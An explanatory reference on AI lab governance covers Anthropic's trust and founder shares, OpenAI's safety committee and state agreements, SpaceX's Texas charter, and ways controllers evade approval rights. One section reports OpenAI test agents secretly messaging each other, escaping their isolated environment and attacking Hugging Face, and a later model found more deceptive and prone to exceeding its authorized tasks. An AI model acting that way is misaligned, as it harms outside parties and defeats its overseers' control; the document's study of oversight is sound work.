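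The people who bought shares in the offering accepted the arrangement, at least in the sense that the prospectus described it on its cover. Demand was several times the number of shares for sale, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. But investors may have disliked the founder share and still expected to make money.

Founders who add such rights after listing can less easily claim that investors consented, because investors bought their shares under other terms. According to the Legal 500 column, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, were in the Court of Chancery because they tried to add founder control seven years late. A shareholder challenge to a new plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta reached the same court in the week of Anthropic's public filing.

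In its filing, Anthropic defends the founder share by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The share also makes a hostile takeover harder, and the company has long worried about advanced AI falling into the wrong hands. Seven co-founders are a safer choice than one if they are willing to disagree with each other. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked together ever since, so outsiders have little way to tell how often they would disagree.

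### The trust and its directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, describes it as a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated goal instead of named beneficiaries. The trust's Class T stock let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain important board actions.

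Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with good reason to weigh the public's interests against investors' when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. People with no financial interest in Anthropic decide whether most of its directors keep their seats, a decision that shareholders alone make at an ordinary public benefit corporation.

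The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. In January 2026 the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who was then leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' direct influence should fade as trustees pick their own replacements, although people often pick others who resemble them.

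The directors have more of a financial stake in Anthropic than the trustees do. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board, has stock units for 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, which wouldn't enrich him personally. Financial Express also lists a proposed $3 million purchase connected with Chris Liddell, another of the trust's directors. These sums are small compared with the founders' fortunes, but they mean that the directors who would vote on a risky release may gain from it.

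Critics also doubt that the trust and its directors know enough about AI risk. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body." *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a complaint that at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible record of concern about catastrophic risks. According to the prospectus, trustees will have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so the trust could have few members who understand a model evaluation.

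The criticism has some merit, though a trustee can ask experts to interpret a test. Vas Narasimhan, another of the trust's directors, runs a drug company, which cannot sell a new product until a regulator has examined the evidence. That experience is useful for judging unfamiliar technical risks. It would be a more serious problem if neither the trustees nor their directors had independent advisers, since they would then depend on Anthropic's staff to learn which risks should concern them.

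### Who can stop a dangerous release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model in three weeks although it has crossed a danger threshold. Ordinary shareholders have no vote on the release. Employees with Class E stock don't either, unless model releases are among the "limited matters" on which they vote. The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to this decision, so they could stop the release only as managers or directors. They hold many of the senior jobs, including chief executive, president, chief science officer and chief compute officer.

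The board could stop the release, even if the company's policies normally leave such decisions to the chief executive. But the release may not need the board's approval. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board.

Narasimhan and Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, both hold seats that the trust fills. They are well placed to hear about a worrying test result, but they could block a release themselves only if the board or the committee's charter gave them that authority. Otherwise, they would have to persuade at least two of the other five directors.

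The trust itself has no express veto over releases. It also can't dismiss Dario Amodei; only the board can, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop the release after the board had allowed it, the trustees would have to learn of it, agree among themselves, remove some of their directors, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. The replacements might also read the evidence differently from the trustees. The trustees might manage all this in three weeks, but they could hardly do it in the four days that a rival's launch might leave.

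A right to choose most of the board also gives little control while seats are vacant. In early October, loops counted three directors chosen by the trust, one vacant trust seat and three other directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have approved it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

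With all four seats filled, the trust's directors have a majority of one, so they can outvote the rest only if none of them changes sides. The prospectus cover says the trust "generally" has the power to elect them, and thezvi describes the rule for one seat as "trickier" than the others. A complication over a single seat could therefore decide whether the trust's directors win a vote.

The trust probably has its strongest influence before any of this happens. Managers who know that the trustees can replace most of the board have a reason to bring them bad news early and to fix a model before its release. That influence depends on managers believing the trustees would act. Anthropic's trustees and managers would both remember how quickly OpenAI's directors had to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023.

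### Who can stop a weaker safety framework

The trust has a better chance of influencing a change to Anthropic's safety framework, because the company can rarely claim that such a change is urgent. The trustees would have time to read a draft, hire an expert and tell their directors what they think. They could also replace a director who seemed ready to approve a reckless change.

The company would still make the decision. Libnanews describes the trust's role as appointing directors and giving advice, which leaves the framework's terms to the directors and managers. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026, the trust had no right of approval that could have blocked the change. The four directors the trust elects could vote against a similar change today if it came before the board.

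The founders' special share has no direct effect here either, since shareholders don't vote on the framework. At present, a majority of the board can accept a weaker framework without asking anyone outside the board. If Anthropic wrote minimum safeguards into its charter, weakening them would require approval from both the directors and the founders, and the charter could also require the trust's consent.

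### Who can remove the trust's powers

The trust looks most secure against attempts to take away its right to elect directors. The board would ordinarily have to propose a charter amendment to do this, and the trust chooses most of the board. The founders could win the general shareholder vote, but Delaware law usually gives a class of stock a separate vote on an amendment that harms its rights. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could block the amendment.

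Anthropic's original account of the trust described provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

These provisions drew early criticism. The blog AI Lab Watch argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, since the company hadn't published the details. The writer then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an amendment affecting the trust had to meet a "Transfer Approval Threshold." The writer was somewhat reassured to find nothing worse in the charter but kept the original concerns.

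Until November 2025, shareholders could meet that threshold in either of two ways, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries. One was a vote of 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and nonvoting preferred stock. The other combined majorities of particular groups, including the founders and holders of preferred stock. Under the second route, the founders and some large investors might have been able to override the trust even if many smaller shareholders objected.

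By October 2026 the charter was stricter, at least as written. loops found that turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not then public. The trust's designers had written that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. That would help against trustees who ignored the trust's purpose, but enforcing the trust's terms is different from abolishing it.

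The listing changed the balance again. thezvi concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus cover doesn't name the limited matters on which Class E votes, so it neither confirms nor refutes this. The conclusion does fit the design of Class E, which would have little purpose if employees only voted alongside other shareholders on general questions.

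The claim also suggests that a simple majority of the general votes is not enough, since the founders already have that and would not need the staff. They would need help if the charter required a larger majority or a separate vote of Class E. The founders have 61% of the general vote, so a two-thirds requirement would leave them about five percentage points short, which they could make up with 14% of the remaining Class A votes. If the old 75% figure applied to today's general votes, they would need about 35% of the remaining votes. A separate Class E vote would leave the decision to the employees, however the other shareholders voted.

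Employees might defend the trust, since they know more about the company's safety practices than any outside investor does and many joined because of its mission. thezvi reports that the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most would have the most votes. But these employees work for the founders, and the charities they support will receive more if the stock rises. Class E shares also disappear when Class F shares do, so they would not protect the trust after the founders had gone.

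Who can override the trust matters as much as how large a majority they need. Fried and Reiter defended a "kill switch" at Anthropic because they wanted trustees to answer to investors. If thezvi is right, the founders and their staff, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, now control that switch. Outside investors could then block neither a dangerous release nor the removal of trustees who might oppose one.

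In a dispute over a particular model, the trust could probably still act faster than the founders. It can replace the directors it appoints without a shareholder vote, while founders who wanted to abolish the trust would probably need time to collect votes from thousands of employees. The trustees might therefore stop a release before losing their powers.

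## Stopping a release: OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that legally controls OpenAI, can stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees can't do. This makes OpenAI the main working example of a halt power over AI. No founder has a voting majority at OpenAI, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, has great practical power. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board. A committee that opposed him would face many of the same difficulties as one at a founder-controlled lab.

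Altman also seems to have become harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Schizer, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss its chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough. If the company had nine such directors, any four could block his dismissal. The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing company directors first, but most of those it would have to replace are its own board members.

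### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In 2023 the non-profit's directors controlled OpenAI's business through a subsidiary, and investors had no say in choosing them. On November 17 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Fortune (2023) reported that over 90% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, offered Altman a job and said he would push for changes to the board. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

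The staff and investors had no votes, but they could deprive the company of the employees who made it valuable. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left overseeing an almost empty company while its former staff did the same work at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

Delaying a model would probably provoke much less resistance. Few engineers would resign over a six-week delay, especially if the committee explained its reasons. A revolt would become more likely if the committee stopped one release after another, because the value of employees' stock would fall.

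People still disagree about whether the directors dismissed Altman over safety. Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly without considering the risks. Sutskever then changed his mind and supported Altman's return. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety concerns.

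Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 added two more explanations. Helen Toner, another director, described a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026). The other explanation was bad legal advice, although *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

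These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who hear about a major launch from social media can't oversee its safety, so a breakdown in trust matters for safety even if no particular danger prompted the dismissal. The episode is also a warning about staff and investors who can leave. But the directors were trying to remove a chief executive, not block a model, so it doesn't show how staff and investors would respond to a halted release.

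### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, leaving the non-profit to do charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to object. California's supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore legally represents everyone a dangerous model might hurt, although only Delaware's voters can remove her.

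After more than a year of review, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a revised plan that kept OpenAI's non-profit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, sets out California's terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms the next day.

The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. It must also consent in writing before the company can:

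- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

These are approval rights, but they protect the structure of the company and don't cover its models.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the restructuring, found this power in the company's charter. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owns 26% of the ordinary equity. If every share had one vote and the Foundation voted against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to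 be in favor. The Foundation would choose the replacement for any director removed.

### What the safety committee can do

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds, so managers can't take away the committee's power by loosening the thresholds. Meta's Oversight Board had no such protection when the company rewrote its rules on hateful speech.

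The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. That right would go beyond the power to halt a release. But OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell whether a release has to wait for the committee's consent.

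The scope of the right is just as unclear. OpenAI has not said publicly which matters it counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the group's report on the first ten months of the new structure. A public release of a dangerous model clearly qualifies. Starting a training run or using an untested model internally should also qualify, since the committee oversees development, but the wording of the power to halt mentions only the release of "models or AI systems".

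The company's charter supports the committee by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Unlike directors at other public benefit corporations, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on these issues.

This rule removes one weakness of contractual vetoes, because directors can't excuse a breach by pointing to the harm a delay would do to shareholders. They could still claim that a quick release served the mission, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their computer systems. A court would struggle to tell whether such a claim was sincere or commercially motivated.

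### Who can enforce the terms

The agreements give outsiders more ways to complain than an ordinary company's charter would, but their effect depends on whether the Foundation and the two attorneys general choose to act.

| Term | Who can enforce it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and removes company directors | The Foundation | By a vote of its board, or in court if the company resists |
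| The Foundation must consent to changes in the structure | The Foundation | By refusing consent, or in court if the company goes ahead |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation can replace directors, and the attorneys general can act against Foundation directors who fail to |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation can sue under its contract, and the attorneys general can act if the committee neglects its duty |
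| The attorneys general get notice of major changes | The attorneys general | In court; California's disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court |

The California agreement is between the attorney general and the Foundation. It gives employees, customers and members of the public no right to demand a halt. Neither party can end it without the other's written consent, but it sets no penalty for a breach.

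The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't start until the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the agreement sets no minimum period for that notice.

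The attorney general has a right to information and enough time to go to court, but no veto. The agreement doesn't require notice of a model release, and it provides for paid experts only for the listed corporate changes. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These meetings could alert the office to a growing danger, but they would be too infrequent for most release decisions.

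Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to stop a dangerous release. That seems right in principle, since the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. But to prove such a failure, the state would need to know what the committee had read and why it had decided as it did. The group therefore wants the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision.

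### How a release reaches the committee

If OpenAI's managers want to release a model that the company's tests have flagged as dangerous, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards under the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's safety committee can ask for more evidence, require stronger safeguards or halt the release.

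Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, gave the best public evidence that it uses these powers. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

His account suggests that models normally go to the committee before release, so its power works somewhat like an approval right. But he didn't give enough detail to show how much the delays tested that power. A two-month delay in the middle of a race with a rival would be far stronger evidence than a week's delay to finish some paperwork. The company also accepted the delays he described, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused.

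The committee depends on the company for information. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive everything the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on safety. But he won't learn of a problem this way if staff never tell the directors about it. The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. OpenAI has agreed to provide the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, but the details are not public.

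State law offers weaker protection. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European rules, and the company can face penalties under California law for violating it. According to Not For Private Gain, this document mostly covers external releases and omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical danger level. The committee would have to enforce that promise itself, if its contract allows.

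### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 happened before any release. In July, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, describes several missed chances to stop them:

- **May:** A team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance.
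- **June 27:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

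The committee's oversight of model development should have covered these decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to stop releases could not have prevented the attack, because the agents were never released. To prevent it, the committee would have needed timely knowledge of the tests and the authority to suspend them.

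Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* that in August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. The company paused some training and testing and promised new safeguards. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra in September.

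The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before one existed. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework when it classified Astra as critical. OpenAI was therefore working out the safeguards as it went along, and the committee had no published standard to hold it to. The committee can demand more than the thresholds require, which is useful in such a case, but it would have had to judge for itself what was enough.

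In late September OpenAI paused training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It then dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done. Tests had also found it more deceptive than its predecessor. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company didn't say whether it would continue internal testing of the model, where most of the year's incidents began.

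No public evidence shows that the committee ordered any of these pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been consulted, or managers may have expected it to object. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision to shelve the model as "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The public evidence shows that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a costly delay, but not that anyone could have imposed one on managers who wanted to continue.

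### Directors on both boards

Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough to overrule the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays weakens that claim, but the overlap between the boards is a good reason for concern.

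When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had named four members of the safety committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If those four were still serving, three were also company directors and could outvote Kolter, the chair. The mission-only rule applies to all four when they act for the committee. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, says of directors with two roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

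The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, but it put them on both boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement. He also has technical knowledge that most corporate directors lack. The Foundation's board has the final say over who runs the company, and its other members can still outvote two independent directors.

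The Foundation also has a financial interest. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The directors wouldn't keep this money, but a successful release would give them more to spend on curing diseases and other good causes. Anthropic's trust does not have this incentive because its Class T stock carries no right to profits.

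### The planned listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed for a stock market listing (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026), but by November it did not plan to list before 2027.

The listing has already drawn attention to the Foundation's powers. According to *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profits, wrote to the SEC asking it to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks and what they might cost investors. Full disclosure would also strengthen the committee's mandate, since investors would have accepted its power in advance.

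Investors might instead demand a weaker committee before they buy. Jesse Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was making it hard to list at a good price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

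## How a controller can escape an approval right, and a clause that tries to prevent it

A controller may be able to escape an approval right without openly defying it, by deleting it, moving the company or its AI work somewhere the right doesn't apply, or making sure that the right's holder learns of a decision too late. Careful drafting can block some of these escapes. Blocking them would be hardest at SpaceX, where the founder has most of the votes and Texas law makes him difficult to challenge.

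### SpaceX under Texas law

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's voting power after the offering at about 82%. About a fifth of all the votes come from 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that Musk can already vote but hasn't earned yet. He will earn a billion of those shares only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people.

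Nobody can dismiss Musk from SpaceX without his consent. The company's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, gives the shares with ten votes each the right to elect at least 51% of the board, and requires a majority of those shares to remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. He held more than 90% of them at the time of the offering.

Outside shareholders would struggle to sue. To bring a lawsuit on the company's behalf, they need 3% of the stock. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) puts SpaceX's value at $1.77 trillion when it priced its shares, so 3% was about $53 billion. Section 21.419 of the Texas Business Organizations Code then presumes that directors and officers acted properly. To win, the shareholders must prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation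 of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Section 21.418 applies the same test to deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. Musk therefore has even less reason than a Delaware controller to ask the other shareholders for approval.

They would also struggle to put a safety proposal on the ballot. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, in force since September 2025, a listed company can choose to accept proposals only from shareholders who hold $1 million or 3% of its voting stock, have held it for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. SpaceX has adopted these limits, so anyone with a proposal has to solicit Musk to reach 67%. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill says it would save companies money and let them concentrate on issues that matter to most shareholders. The limits don't cover nominations of directors, but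 Musk's votes decide those elections.

SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) send disputes to the Texas Business Court. They use arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, only for a dispute that a court has finally ruled to be outside that arrangement, although Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that all shareholder claims would have to go to arbitration. In either court or arbitration, shareholders have no jury and can't sue as a class. The 3% rule probably wouldn't stop someone from enforcing their own approval right, since that isn't a claim on the company's behalf, but they would have to bring the case alone.

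### Amending the charter

Suppose SpaceX's charter gave holders of its one-vote shares a veto over any weakening of its safety framework. Musk could probably remove that veto by amending the charter. Directors he had elected would propose the amendment, and he would pass it with his own votes.

SpaceX's charter uses an option in Texas law to remove most of the separate votes that would let holders of a class of stock block a harmful amendment. It also requires only a simple majority where Texas law would otherwise require a larger one, and lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting. Federal rules would normally still require the company to inform its shareholders 20 days before an amendment took effect, but the shareholders couldn't vote it down.

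Nobody can change the rights of SpaceX's ten-vote shares without the approval of the holders of a majority of those shares. A right to approve safety decisions would need the same kind of protection. It would also have to be in the charter, because SpaceX's board can rewrite the bylaws by itself.

### Merging or moving to another state

A controller can remove an approval right without amending it by merging the company into a new one whose charter leaves the right out. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary in a deal that would have eliminated its preferred stock. The preferred shareholders had a vote on harmful changes to their rights "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court held that these words entitled them to vote on the merger. In an earlier case, preferred shareholders whose charter didn't mention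 mergers had no vote.

A company can also convert from one state's law to another's. It remains the same legal entity but adopts a new charter, which can omit the old approval right. Since 2022, a Delaware company has needed only its board's approval and a majority of the shareholder votes to convert. A controller with most of the votes and a cooperative board therefore needs nobody else's consent, unless the charter requires it.

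The leading case on such moves concerns TripAdvisor, a travel company that wanted to move its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. The plan would have failed without the controlling shareholder's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that the court should review the move for fairness because it reduced the controller's exposure to lawsuits, a benefit the other shareholders didn't share.

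The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed him on February 4, 2025 and applied the business judgment rule. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear-Day Approval of Reincorporation* explains that fairness review may still apply if a company moves to avoid a pending or threatened lawsuit. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court* (2025) emphasizes that nobody had alleged this about TripAdvisor.

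A lab's controller would therefore be safest moving before any dispute began. If the holder of a safety veto had already threatened to sue, a court might require proof that the move was fair. But since SB 21, approval by a committee of disinterested directors would probably protect the move even then.

SpaceX used to be a Delaware company. Its *Texas Certificate of Conversion* (2024) is dated February 14, 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge canceled Musk's stock options at Tesla.

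### Moving the work to an affiliate

An approval right at one company doesn't automatically bind another company with the same owner. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes how Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his social network, X, and then became part of SpaceX. The prospectus treats both deals, in March 2025 and February 2026, as transactions between companies under common control. There is no sign that Musk was trying to avoid a veto, but a controller could use similar deals to move AI work to a company the veto doesn't cover.

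A controller could also start the next project at another company. Company law normally stops directors from taking business opportunities that belong to their company. SpaceX's charter gives up its claim to these opportunities unless they came to a director "expressly and solely" through their role at SpaceX. If Musk developed a plan for a new AI lab in any other capacity, SpaceX would have little basis to object. The waiver wouldn't let him take the weights of existing Grok models, which are company property, but he could hire people who know how to build new ones.

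### Changing the label, the holder or the facts

A controller can leave an approval right in place but describe a decision as one the right doesn't cover. Goosehead's settlement created such an exception in advance by exempting any "related" line of business from the founders' veto. A lab could keep its protected safety framework on its website but start following a weaker policy under another name. OpenAI already has two safety documents with different promises, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which one applies to a particular case.

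The controller may instead replace the people who hold the right, for example by introducing a term limit like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

Shareholders are harder to replace, but a company can influence who counts as an outsider. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, manages funds with about 503 million one-vote shares, 7.6% of those Musk didn't own at the offering. SpaceX doesn't list him among the independent members of its compensation committee. If a safety vote excluded only Musk's shares, Gracias's funds would still count as outside shareholders. SpaceX's board can also create preferred stock with as many votes as it chooses and sell it to a friendly investor, usually without asking shareholders.

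Withholding information may be the easiest way for a controller to escape an approval right, because most such rights take effect only when the company asks for consent. Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT's launch too late to object to it.

### Acting first and paying damages

If money is the only remedy for ignoring an approval right, a controller can ignore the right and pay the damages. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model was worth $9 billion to the lab's shareholders. If the lab expected to pay $1 billion in damages for breaking its promise, the shareholders would still gain $8 billion. The damages might be much lower, since a safety panel loses no money when a lab ignores it.

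Unilever's dispute with the board of Ben & Jerry's shows the problem on a smaller scale. The board sued after Unilever had transferred the Hebrew trademarks, and the settlement let the Israeli licensee keep the business. To stop the transfer, the board would have needed an injunction before it happened.

SpaceX's bylaws say that damages alone may not be enough if somebody breaks the rules on where to sue, and they allow injunctions against such breaches. A safety clause could use the same wording.

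### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, and no company has adopted it. It would go in the charter of a founder-controlled Delaware lab and give an approval right to a panel of trustees, who would hold a special share with no economic value. A real version would need many more definitions.

1. The company may not weaken its safety framework without the safety panel's written consent. Weakening includes raising a danger threshold, removing or postponing a safeguard, making a required test easier, granting a waiver, relying on an exception, or following any other policy that has one of these effects.
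2. The panel has five members, who serve single six-year terms and decide by majority. They may have no financial interest in the company or its competitors and no ties to its controller. The panel fills vacancies from a list drawn up by an independent scientific academy. Only a court may remove a member, for misconduct or incapacity.
3. When it asks for consent, the company must give the panel the exact change, its reasons, all relevant test results, any written objections from staff, and an outside evaluator's report. The chief executive must certify that this file is complete. The panel may question staff in private.
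4. The panel has ten business days from receiving the complete file. It must give written reasons for a refusal, and these may concern only the risk to other people. The company may ask a court to set aside a refusal made for any other reason.
5. If the panel doesn't answer in time, it has refused. The company may apply again.
6. The company may tighten its framework at any time without consent. It may reverse a change that it labeled temporary when it made it.
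7. The company must make its subsidiaries comply. It may not give model weights or training code to a successor, or to another company under the same control, until that company has accepted this clause.
8. The company may not amend this clause, merge into another company, move to another state or take any other step that would weaken the clause without two approvals. One must come from the panel and the other from a majority of all votes held by disinterested shareholders. The company must give 30 days' notice, and any step it takes without both approvals is void.
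9. The panel may seek an injunction, and so may disinterested shareholders who own at least 1% of the publicly traded stock. The company accepts that damages are an inadequate remedy and pays the panel's reasonable legal costs.

Under the fifth item, silence counts as a refusal because the controller might otherwise benefit from a panel that was short of members or overwhelmed with paperwork. But this also lets a lazy panel block a change without explaining why. The company could reapply and, if that failed, ask a court to remove members who didn't do their job.

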